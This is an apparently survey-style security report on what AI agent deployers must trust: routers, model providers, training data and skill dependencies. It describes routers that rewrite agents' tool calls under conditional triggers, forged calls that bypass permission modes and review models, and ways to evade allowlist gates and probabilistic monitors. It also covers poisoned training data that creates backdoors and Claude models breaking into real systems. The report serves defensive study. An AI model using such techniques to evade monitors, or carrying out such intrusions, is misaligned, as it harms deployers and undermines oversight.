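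One router was quietly sending some of its traffic to an open marketplace, where sellers offered models at the lowest price and logged the requests. Someone in France took passwords from two of the prompts and tried by hand to log in to a server with them. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

Dragos also found that attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that run models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Some of those requests had been rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying them as they arrived. OpenRouter then removed three providers but hadn't named them by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos hasn't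 named its three either, so deployers can't tell from either announcement which companies to avoid.

### A test of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of routers' conduct, *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu (a second-hand marketplace) and shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They looked for routers that altered tool calls on their way back to the agent or copied secrets from the traffic. An operator can make tampering with tool calls harder to notice by replacing a software package with a lookalike, or by altering calls only under certain conditions.

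According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, the researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on tasks that required shell commands, package installations and file changes. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second agent reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it returned a tool call rewritten to use a command or package that an attacker controlled.

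The researchers also planted secrets in the traffic. Some were working keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the researchers monitored whether anyone used them. Others were keys to Ethereum wallets holding small amounts of cryptocurrency.

| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a returned tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Malicious code only under set conditions (included above) | 0 | 2 |
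| Later use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Money taken from a planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet lost less than $50. Routers can be chained, so whoever altered a call or used a key may have been further along the chain than the router under test, but the deployer is exposed either way.

The sample comes mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of the free routers. It excludes invitation-only routers and those that companies run for their own staff. Liu and colleagues mention OpenRouter and the widely used open-source router LiteLLM as background but didn't test them. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a large commercial router misbehaves.

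These figures are also weak evidence on whether paid routers are safer than free ones. One in 28 is 3.6%, but even for a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 18%. None of the paid routers led to the use of a planted key, but a sample of 28 would contain no such cases about 30% of the time even if paid routers did this as often as free ones.

The counts for the routers tested are more likely to be too low than too high, because an operator can copy a password and keep it for later without leaving anything to observe.

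### Misconduct that testing misses

One of the two conditional routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only when the agent was running without human approval and working on a project written in Rust or Go. A deployer who tried the first router for an afternoon, or the second with a Python project, would have found nothing wrong.

A longer test exposes a router's misbehavior only if the test meets the conditions that trigger it. Crosley lists five kinds of trigger that Liu and colleagues describe: the tool in use, words in the content, features of the user, the time and the number of requests. Someone who tested the invoice agent's router only with small sample invoices would not learn how its operator treats large ones. Good trial results are evidence that the router is reliable, but only weak evidence that its operator is honest.

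### Leaked keys and decoy routers

An honest operator can also expose customers by relying on somebody else's key or server. Liu and colleagues tested this in two ways.

Researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and the researchers could see more than seven Codex sessions. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of routers was using the key.

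They also set up weakly secured decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. They eventually became part of the routes other people's agents used, and handled about 2 billion tokens. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

The researchers could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was already running tool calls without asking for approval, so a simple altered command would probably have been enough. These users had chosen the first router but could not see that their work was also passing through a researcher's decoy. People who use cheap relays may be less careful, so the 91% may not hold for Codex users in general.

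### What coding agents do with an altered response

Liu and colleagues also built their own malicious router and connected OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code to it. None of the four agents checked whether a response had changed since it left the provider. At least 99.6% of altered calls reached the agents in a valid form, but the test didn't measure how many the agents would execute.

Fu, Li and colleagues measured this in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026). They recorded agents working on three real bug-fixing tasks, then replayed the recorded responses with one malicious tool call inserted at a random point. They wrote 400 malicious calls and tried each on all three tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. In the crudest version, the malicious call replaced the model's response. In the subtlest, a model regenerated the whole response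 to include the malicious call, leaving no visible join.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls in any version. Changing the permission settings made no difference in the ten configurations tested, for two reasons:

- Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but Fu and colleagues found that it enforced this through instructions in the prompt. Those instructions restrain the model, and the forged call didn't come from the model.
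- Some agents ask a model to review risky actions first. The review request went through the same router, so the operator could tamper with the check as well as the action.

The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one at a time, so the result doesn't measure how often a person would notice. They also ran each combination only once. Still, the deployer would have seen little sign of trouble in the agent's work, because the share of tasks completed fell by less than one percentage point with two of the models and by about seven points with the other two.

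Luo and colleagues found the same problem with software tests. They altered bug fixes for Django, a web framework, and in 69.0% of cases the result passed all the public tests but failed a hidden security check. On a benchmark of more general agent tasks, changing one field misdirected the agent 89.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, whereas a router's operator can overwrite the model's answer.

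### Checks the deployer can run

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that work without the provider's help. A policy gate refuses commands that download from sites or install packages not on an allowlist. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A transparency log records requests and responses so that someone can investigate later. Fu and colleagues tested a similar allowlist. They also had a separate model review each call, and connected to that model directly rather than through the router.

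| Defence | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls affected |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gate (Liu and colleagues) | 100% | 1.0% of harmless commands blocked |
| Anomaly screening (Liu and colleagues) | 89.0% of plain alterations; 50.0% of package swaps; 50.9% of conditional attacks | 6.7% of harmless calls flagged |
| Transparency log (Liu and colleagues) | None; it only keeps a record | None |
| Allowlist (Fu and colleagues) | 30.8% to 44.1% | 29.7% to 43.9% of all blocked calls were harmless |
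| Review by a separate model (Fu and colleagues) | 39.1% to 64.4% | 9.0% to 53.2% of all blocked calls were harmless |

The last two figures for harmless calls use a different denominator from the first two, so they can't be compared directly.

The policy gate caught every attack in one study, while a similar allowlist caught less than half in the other, probably because the studies used different kinds of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested the gate on 1,000 malicious commands that downloaded or installed something, which is what the gate examines. The 400 calls in the other study included 123 that wrote or edited files, and a harmful edit to a program may not involve a website or package.

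The 100% figure also applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the gate. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker use a permitted site, or a script already on the machine, every sample got past the gate. They recommend it as a coarse filter that a deployer can install today. Anomaly screening was weaker, catching 43.5% of plain alterations and almost none of the package swaps when they set it to flag only 1% of harmless calls.

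None of these defences would help the invoice agent much, because an altered account number looks like any other and involves no unusual command or website. The clerk's register works better because it compares the number with a source that the router can't reach. The router's operator could still swap one real supplier's account for another's, or raise an amount to just below the payment limit. Ordinary code in the harness could catch both changes by comparing each draft with the purchase order, without sending either through the model.

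### Responses signed by the provider

The checks above judge whether a tool call looks acceptable. To find out whether the model produced it, the agent needs something from the provider that the router can't forge. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, much as mail servers sign email under the DKIM standard. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool's name and arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a fresh random number supplied by the agent. The number stops a router from passing off an old response as new. The agent would check the signature before acting.

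The proposed fields don't include the prompt. A router's operator could therefore change the account number in an invoice on its way to the model, then deliver a genuine, correctly signed response to the false invoice. Luo and colleagues avoid this in their own design, sign-c, by having a small program beside the agent sign each outgoing request as well.

Routers often reformat messages for harmless reasons, which would invalidate a signature over the whole message, so with sign-c the provider signs only a standardised form of the fields that the harness acts on. A dishonest operator might also remove the signature, so the agent's side remembers which routes should be signed and rejects any unsigned response from them. In tests on new-api, a popular open-source router, sign-c rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and it added 0.0167% to the response time.

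Signing alone still lets the router read everything. Luo and colleagues offer an optional layer that encrypts the body of each message and leaves only the routing details readable. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) instead proposes running the router inside protected hardware.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. In October, Crosley wrote that providers did not yet offer signing. In *Feature request*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a way to verify responses, and the reply suggests adding a digital signature.

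Some smaller services sign their responses. EigenCloud's *Verify Signature* states that every response from its EigenAI service carries a signature over the model's name, the prompt and the output. Phala issues signed receipts, but ordinary client software doesn't check them, so a deployer has to install a separate verifier. The open-source library *llm_sign* lets anyone who runs a compatible service add signatures. A deployer who needs a model from one of the large companies can't yet get this protection through a router.

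### Running the router yourself

A company can avoid an outside router service by running the routing software itself. LiteLLM, a common choice, gives access to more than 100 providers through one interface. The company then has to trust the people who write and publish LiteLLM, and anyone who can break into its copy.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM router, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main site for distributing Python packages. Coopersmith (2026) reported in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* that version 1.82.8 ran a credential-stealing script every time Python started, so attackers could steal a machine's keys even if nobody used the router. PyPI blocked the packages about three hours after the upload, according to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*. Developers noticed the attack because a mistake in the malware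 kept starting new processes until machines crashed, according to Trend Micro. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

In a statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, LiteLLM's developers trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran while preparing releases. Crosley adds that the attackers used Trivy to steal the token that let them publish on PyPI. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one. The developers' account is more credible because they were better placed to know the cause.

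If the statement is right, a company running LiteLLM depended on the security of Trivy, a scanner it may never have installed. The company could be protected without knowing about Trivy, though, because LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the router and everything it needs to run, used fixed versions of its dependencies. The statement reports that customers running this image were unaffected.

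Later flaws let people who already had an account on a company's router gain more access than they were meant to have. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that researchers at Obsidian Security had combined three vulnerabilities in LiteLLM to take full control of the server from an ordinary account. This control exposed every provider key, prompt and response on the server. LiteLLM had released a complete fix on 2 May.

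A separate flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM allows requests to include certain connection settings and had a list of settings to refuse, but the list was incomplete and the check missed settings nested inside other parts of the request. Fixes reached PyPI in August. The official severity score is a medium 6.5 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs an account, but that requirement offers little protection to a company that gives accounts to all its developers.

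Outsiders have also attacked these routers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders who exploited LiteLLM servers exposed to the internet, collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency on the machines.

If the invoice agent's company ran LiteLLM itself, it would no longer have to trust the router company, but it would have to trust LiteLLM's maintainers, the operators of PyPI and, whenever a flaw like these is present, every employee with an account on the router. The company would decide who has an account and when to install updates, but it would also have to install them promptly, which an outside router company would otherwise do.

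## What must a deployer take on trust about the model and its provider?

Without a router, the invoice agent would send its requests directly to a model provider. The company would still see only the text and tool calls that come back, so it would have to trust the provider to run the model it sells. It would also have to trust whoever trained that model and anyone who can get into the provider's systems.

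### Is it the advertised model?

Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by quietly using something cheaper. It might use a smaller model from the same family, or a quantized copy, which stores each of the model's weights in fewer bits. It might also switch versions when demand is high, or add hidden instructions to every prompt. (A router's operator can do all of this too.)

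Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the audit as a test between two distributions. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model gives response y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) the probability that the service does. The auditor chooses between two hypotheses:

- H₀ (honest provider): P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x that users might send
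- H₁ (substitution): the two differ for some x

The auditor collects responses from the service and from a reference copy of the model, then measures how far apart they are. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are responses from the reference, b and b′ are responses from the service, and k counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. If the distributions are identical, the terms cancel and the result is zero. Real samples never give exactly zero, so the auditor shuffles the responses between the two groups many times and recalculates. The provider fails if the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, so an honest provider fails about one audit in 20.

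In April 2025, Cai and colleagues tried this test and several others that use only text:

- Classifiers trained to tell a model's writing from that of its quantized copy scored between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier research, similar classifiers scored about 98% on unrelated models and about 80% on larger and smaller models from one family.
- When asked what they were, models usually named their family but gave their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" made most of them give a false name.
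- On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%.
- The MMD test caught quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but not if only 20% of the responses came from the quantized copy. It then raised the alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider.

A quantized copy is hard to catch because its responses differ from the original's by less than the original's own responses differ from one another. Honest providers' outputs also differ slightly because their hardware and software round numbers differently. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copy, with the models set to always choose the most likely token. They never got an exact match, so an auditor who required identical text would fail every provider.

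Log probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next token, reveal much smaller changes. But the provider has to release them, and the auditor needs a reference copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025, OpenAI released the 20 highest for each token and Anthropic released none. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider. They saw more promise in protected hardware that can prove which model it is running, but only the provider can install it.

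### Fingerprinting a model by its choice of tools

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, look at which tools a model picks instead of what it writes. Given several tools that would do the same job, such as three for creating a calendar event, each model has its own preferences, which come from training. The audit has four steps:

1. Write 20 small tasks, each with several equivalent tools, and shuffle the order of the tools every time.
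2. Send each task 50 times to the service and 50 times to a trusted reference copy.
3. For each tool in each task, find the share of calls that went to it. Square the difference between the service's share and the reference's, and add up the squares.
4. Shuffle the results between the two groups 1,000 times, as in the MMD test, and fail the service if the real total is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

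The researchers compared AgentProv with two text-based tests, MET (the MMD test above) and RUT, which uses the reference model's token probabilities. They first compared all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models. They then added a hidden system prompt to five models without changing the weights. The prompts ranged from a single space to a 50-token customer-service instruction.

| Test | Substitutions caught | False alarms caused by a hidden prompt |
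|---|---|---|
| MET | 630 of 630 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| RUT | 630 of 630 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| AgentProv | 630 of 630 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

All three tests caught every substitution, so AgentProv's advantage is fewer false positives. With only 15 trials, the 7% is a rough figure. Even if the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.2% to 32%.

False alarms matter because hidden prompts are common. In a scan of 75 services on OpenRouter, 44% departed from the model's official prompt format. An earlier audit with MET flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, but some of these may have been running the right model with extra instructions. Hidden prompts are less likely to explain other reports, such as a survey of companies that resell access to models, which found one service selling GPT-5 but running GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

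AgentProv accepted seven of nine OpenRouter services, while RUT accepted two and MET accepted one. Nobody outside those services knows which verdicts were correct. RUT rejected one Llama service that AgentProv accepted, possibly because the service used a different numerical precision. If so, AgentProv ignores some compression as well as harmless changes to the prompt. AgentProv also accepted all nine OpenAI models that the researchers bought through OpenRouter, using OpenAI's own service as the reference.

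An AgentProv audit takes about 1,000 requests and costs well under $1. A provider can evade it by running the real model some of the time. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o, AgentProv detected the substitution if 40% of requests still went to the real model, but not if 50% did. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced GPT-5.4, AgentProv missed the substitution even at 40%. A provider could also recognise the test tasks and send only those to the real model, so Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private and replacing them often.

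The audit also needs a trusted reference. A deployer can compare a reseller with OpenAI's own service, but has no such reference for OpenAI's service itself. The deployer can still record a fingerprint when it approves a model and repeat the test every week. That would reveal a later change, but not a model that was wrong from the start.

### Watermarks in reasoning summaries

Some providers return a short summary of the model's reasoning with each answer. In October 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, proposed hiding a mark in it. Their system, SUMMARK, works as follows:

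1. An outside auditor uses a secret key to choose a list of tokens for each model, covering about 30% of the vocabulary. The lists overlap only a little.
2. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries favour the tokens on its list. The provider uses the add-on whenever it writes a summary.
3. To check a summary of T tokens, the auditor counts how many are on the claimed model's list. If the count is C, the score is Z = (C − μ(T)) / σ(T), where μ(T) and σ(T) are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries.
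4. A score below a set threshold suggests that another model wrote the summary.

The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. SUMMARK caught 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. It detected compressed models less consistently, catching an 8-bit copy of the smallest model between 4% and 45% of the time, depending on the subject. Rewriting the summaries through a second language cut detection on mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate genuine summaries passed 63% of the time.

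SUMMARK authenticates the summary but not the answer, so a provider could have the real model write the summaries while a cheaper one chooses the tool calls. It also needs the provider's cooperation. A large customer could require it in a contract, but a deployer can't use it if the provider refuses.

### A monitor that is right 99% of the time

Even a deployer that knew exactly which model was running couldn't be sure what the model would do. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast models with the usual parts of a trusted computing base. For example, once a processor marks a region of memory as data, it never runs anything stored there as a program. But a model trained never to do something will refuse only with some probability, which depends on the prompt and the rest of its context. The model is also opaque, and nobody can prove that it will always follow a policy, although engineers can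 sometimes prove this for ordinary software.

This matters most when a model serves as a security check. Suppose a monitor reads each of the invoice agent's drafts and catches 99% of fraudulent ones. That would be good protection against honest mistakes, but a thief can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, by the same arithmetic as for a list of singly trusted parties.

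| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 459 | 99.0% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If the monitor always rejects a certain trick, repeating it won't help, but an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the table's figures. Christodorescu and colleagues note that attackers can search systematically for inputs that look harmless but still cause a violation.

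The company can limit an attacker's attempts by investigating a supplier after the first blocked draft. This works less well if the attacker can buy access to the same monitor model and practise on it beforehand, because the company never sees those failed attempts.

Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences built on a probabilistic component may be impossible. They recommend checking the model's decisions against outside information that doesn't depend on a model. SkillFence, for example, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant that has misheard a request. The clerk's register of account numbers provides the same kind of check on the invoice agent, and repeated attempts don't change the result.

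### The people who supply training data

A model's behaviour can also depend on people who have no contact with the deployed agent, including those who wrote its training examples, the companies that sell datasets, and the makers of any other model whose output it learned from. The invoice agent's list of parties groups them all under the trainer's entry.

Trainers screen their data for harmful content, but screening can miss examples that look innocent. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that Claude, given a monitor to practise against, wrote data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misbehave. They deliberately set up the test to favour Claude, never deployed the resulting models, and describe screening as only one of several defences at Anthropic.

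Testing a dataset by training a model on it can also miss poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with no effect by itself can create a backdoor once a trainer adds clean data. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones made for other users. This copy answered 72% of unrelated questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and always answered in English when it didn't.

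Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training cannot separate their links to German. It links German mostly to the task, and the effect disappears when the questions are about something else. The clean examples have the same task without German, so only the name can explain the difference.

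The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers took examples of a model gaming its tests, each with an instruction that asked for this behaviour, and added the model's ordinary answers. Under that instruction, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The rate hardly changed under a normal instruction, so a safety test that used only normal instructions would have missed the problem.

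The models were small, and poisoned examples made up a large share of the training data, about 5% in the main experiment. The backdoor also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and clean data in a similar format. The experiments therefore don't show how easily an outsider could poison a leading company's model. But they show that a trainer can't establish that a supplier's dataset is safe by testing it separately, because the effect may depend on the other training data.

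Unwanted traits can get past a filter even without an attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Much of this came from the model that had written its training answers. Having a different model answer some small sets of prompts removed the behaviour, while deleting those prompts didn't. A deployer must therefore also trust the maker of the model that writes the answers.

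Whoever holds the training data can look for such problems afterwards. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) presents a way to score millions of training examples by how they would change the model. In Tulu, an open training set, the method found examples that weakened safety even though nobody had planted them. Deployers rarely have the training data, and having the weights isn't enough either. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 small models by adjusting the models' internal activity. Their most successful method required knowing the trigger, which a user normally wouldn't know.

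### The provider's staff and suppliers

A provider's employee with the right access could read a customer's prompts or change the model's instructions for that customer alone. If the change affected only requests about invoices, a fingerprint test would probably miss it, because the test uses other tasks. The provider's suppliers may also have access, and customers seldom know who those suppliers are.

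In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells security tools, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded the company. The agents exploited flaws in other vendors' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026).

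Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic records of user accounts. It said that they had first spent several days trying to break into its own software and failed. The fullest account of both sides is a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). According to Anthropic, the researchers did not reach:

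- the messages that customers send to its models
- the models' replies
- the code of its AI systems
- the models' weights

Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

Cathedral argued that the intrusion shows weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, breaking the rules of the bug-bounty programme (which pays outsiders for finding flaws) and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, head of security at the software company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Washington Post*. He considered the problem real and common to most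 companies, but thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

If Anthropic's account is right, the intruders could not have read the invoice agent's prices or altered a payment. A stolen account record could still help someone impersonate the provider in an email to the company's administrators. Other providers have done worse, since the thieves that Dragos detected got customers' prompts.

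A supplier can also cause harm by mistake, and the provider may be slow to find out. An outside partner built some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to have no internet access but had it because of a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. Anthropic did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August.

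### What the deployer can check

| What the deployer relies on | What it can check | What it has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller runs the model it names | Tool choices, against the official service | Substitution in part of the traffic |
| A provider runs the open-weight model it names | Tool choices, against a copy the deployer runs | Substitution in part of the traffic, and perhaps some compression |
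| The maker of a closed model runs the version it names | Tool choices, against an earlier fingerprint | That the first sample was genuine |
| The model handles invoices properly | Results on its own test invoices, including forged ones | Rare failures and unknown triggers |
| Nobody has corrupted the training data | Usually nothing | The trainer's own screening |
| The provider's staff and suppliers leave requests alone | Incident notices and outside reviews | Nearly everything else |

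Deployers can learn from an outside review only as much as the provider lets the reviewer see. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither. METR expects different terms in future.

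For payments, the clerk's register lets the invoice agent's company accept most of the right-hand column. Nothing comparable protects the suppliers' prices. Anyone at the provider with access to the requests can copy the prices without changing any response.

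## Whom do tools and skills bring with them?

The invoice agent's PDF skill and purchase-order server each have one row in the company's list of trusted parties. Their authors may have built them from other people's work, so either row can stand for many people the company has never heard of.

### What an installation grants

When a deployer installs an MCP server or a skill, the author of that server or skill gains influence in up to three ways. The harness copies the server's tool descriptions or the skill's instructions into the model's prompt, where they can affect how the agent uses everything else. The author's code may also run with the rights of the user who started it. And if the tool needs software packages, other skills or online services, the people who write or run those gain influence too.

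Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so installing one gives "complete control over the agent's identity". This is true of the invoice agent, whose skill runs with the full rights of the agent's account. A sandbox like Codex's limits what a skill's scripts can access, but the skill's instructions still go to the model, which can call tools outside the sandbox.

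An MCP server that runs on its operator's machine gets no rights on the deployer's machine, but it receives whatever the agent sends it and can return false answers. Anyone who takes over the server's address can do the same. The security company OX found that some public servers used expired domains, which a stranger could register, and others used consumer tunnels, services that connect a program on a private computer to the internet. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX indexed 15,465 servers and found no marketplace that vetted them.

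### Recovering dependencies from prose and scripts

Ordinary software usually lists the packages it needs in a standard file, which a scanner can read. Skills have no such file. An author may write "first extract the tables with the table skill" in the middle of a paragraph, or put an installation command in a script. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, present a program, SkillDepAnalyzer, that recovers these dependencies:

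1. It separates the skill's structured header, which usually gives a name and description, from the instructions and scripts.
2. It collects every possible dependency from all three.
3. It decides which ones are real. An installation command is enough to establish that the skill needs a package. If the text only mentions a package, the program looks for an exact match in the package registry and checks that the context suggests a real need. To match another skill, it looks for the right repository and file path as well as the name. It keeps doubtful cases as notes, outside the dependency graph.
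4. It analyses each of those skills in the same way and looks up what each package depends on. It keeps a list of skills it has visited, so that two skills that refer to each other don't cause an endless loop.
5. It writes the result as a SkillBOM, a bill of materials that lists skills, packages and services.

SkillDepAnalyzer records the outside services a skill uses but doesn't trace what those services depend on. If a skill sends documents to a text-recognition company, the SkillBOM can include that company but not its suppliers.

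To test the program, two researchers separately listed the dependencies in 500 skills. They agreed on 1,581 and settled 11 disputed cases by discussion, which added five more. Of the dependencies that SkillDepAnalyzer reported, 92% were real (its precision), and it found 98% of the real ones (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.92 × 0.98 / (0.92 + 0.98) = 0.95

It scored the same on 100 skills with graphs three to five layers deep. On packages alone it scored 0.93, while the best of five ordinary SBOM generators scored 0.58. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a general language model, scored 0.52 on all three kinds of dependency, but the researchers gave it only one fixed prompt, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

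### What 1.43 million skills depend on

Jia and colleagues then ran SkillDepAnalyzer on 1,434,046 public skills, about 87% of those that the SkillsMP registry listed on 6 June 2026. They found that 22.25% directly use an outside service, 15.48% need a package and 8.92% need another skill. These groups overlap, and 36.60% of skills have at least one dependency. So most skills bring in nobody beyond their author and distributor. Skill headers seldom declare dependencies, and only 1.40% of all skills have a header field that could do so.

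A skill that reuses another skill also takes on that skill's packages. When a skill depends on a package from npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, the package comes through another skill in 71.87% of cases. For PyPI, the Python equivalent, the figure is 73.33%. For example, 1,495 skills directly require rimraf, a package that deletes files, and another 5,160 inherit it without mentioning it.

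A minority of skills with very large dependency graphs account for much of this. The median skill has half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones, but at the 99th percentile the ratio is 130.5 to one. The most extreme case, windows-95-web-designer, names three other skills and no packages, yet brings in 1,754 packages. If each package had an independent 0.01% chance of turning malicious in a year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9999^1754, or 16.1%.

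Counting components can also exaggerate the number of parties. One collection contains 140 skills about storing Bitcoin that all refer to one another. A user who installs one may end up with all 140, but they come from the same repository, so they add only one party, whoever controls that repository.

A skill's name often doesn't identify which skill an author meant. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other, and 99.31% of the shared names belong to skills with different contents. An instruction to "use the invoice-reader skill" could therefore lead one agent to the intended skill and another to a stranger's. The same ambiguity affects SkillDepAnalyzer, so some of its links may lead to a skill that a real agent wouldn't have chosen.

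### What a reader of the first file would miss

Jia and colleagues searched the skills for text patterns that often accompany security problems, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. They also looked for skills that security companies had publicly reported as malicious. The table gives the number of skills that show either sign or depend on something that does. The last column gives the share of these skills in which the sign appears only in a dependency.

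| Sign | Skills affected | Only in a dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous code | 3,342 | 78.43% |
| Sending out credentials | 1,189 | 68.29% |
| Exposed secrets | 577 | 65.34% |
| Prompt injection | 1,413 | 64.61% |
| Downloading and running remote code | 6,097 | 63.77% |
| Backdoor or persistence commands | 454 | 60.13% |
| Match with a publicly reported malicious skill | 194 | 13.40% |

For the six text patterns, a reviewer who read only the installed skill's own file would have missed 60% to 78% of the affected skills. Many legitimate installers also download and run code, and the researchers call the matches audit signals rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. For the publicly reported malicious skills, the share missed falls to 13.40%, or 26 skills. The hidden layers contain much that a reviewer would want to see, but the study doesn't establish that most malicious skills arrive through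 them.

The figures for packages should be read with similar care. Of 3,413 skills that depend on axios, a popular package that attackers once compromised, 98.01% inherit it, but most versions of axios are harmless. The danger comes from instructions that don't specify a version, because the agent then installs whichever one the registry supplies at the time.

Malicious components can also stay in circulation after researchers expose them. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, a known malicious skill, in a public collection. They also found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp, the email server that copied outgoing messages to an outsider. Other skills in the same repository depend on that skill without naming the server.

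### The invoice agent's PDF skill

The company can draw the same kind of graph for its own skill. Suppose the PDF skill has the following dependencies, each from a different author or company:

```
PDF skill (author A)
├── PDF-reading package (author B)
│   └── image-decoding package (author C)
├── table-extraction skill (author D)
│   ├── temporary-file package (author E)
│   └── currency skill (author F)
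│       └── web-request package (author G)
└── text-recognition service (company H)
```

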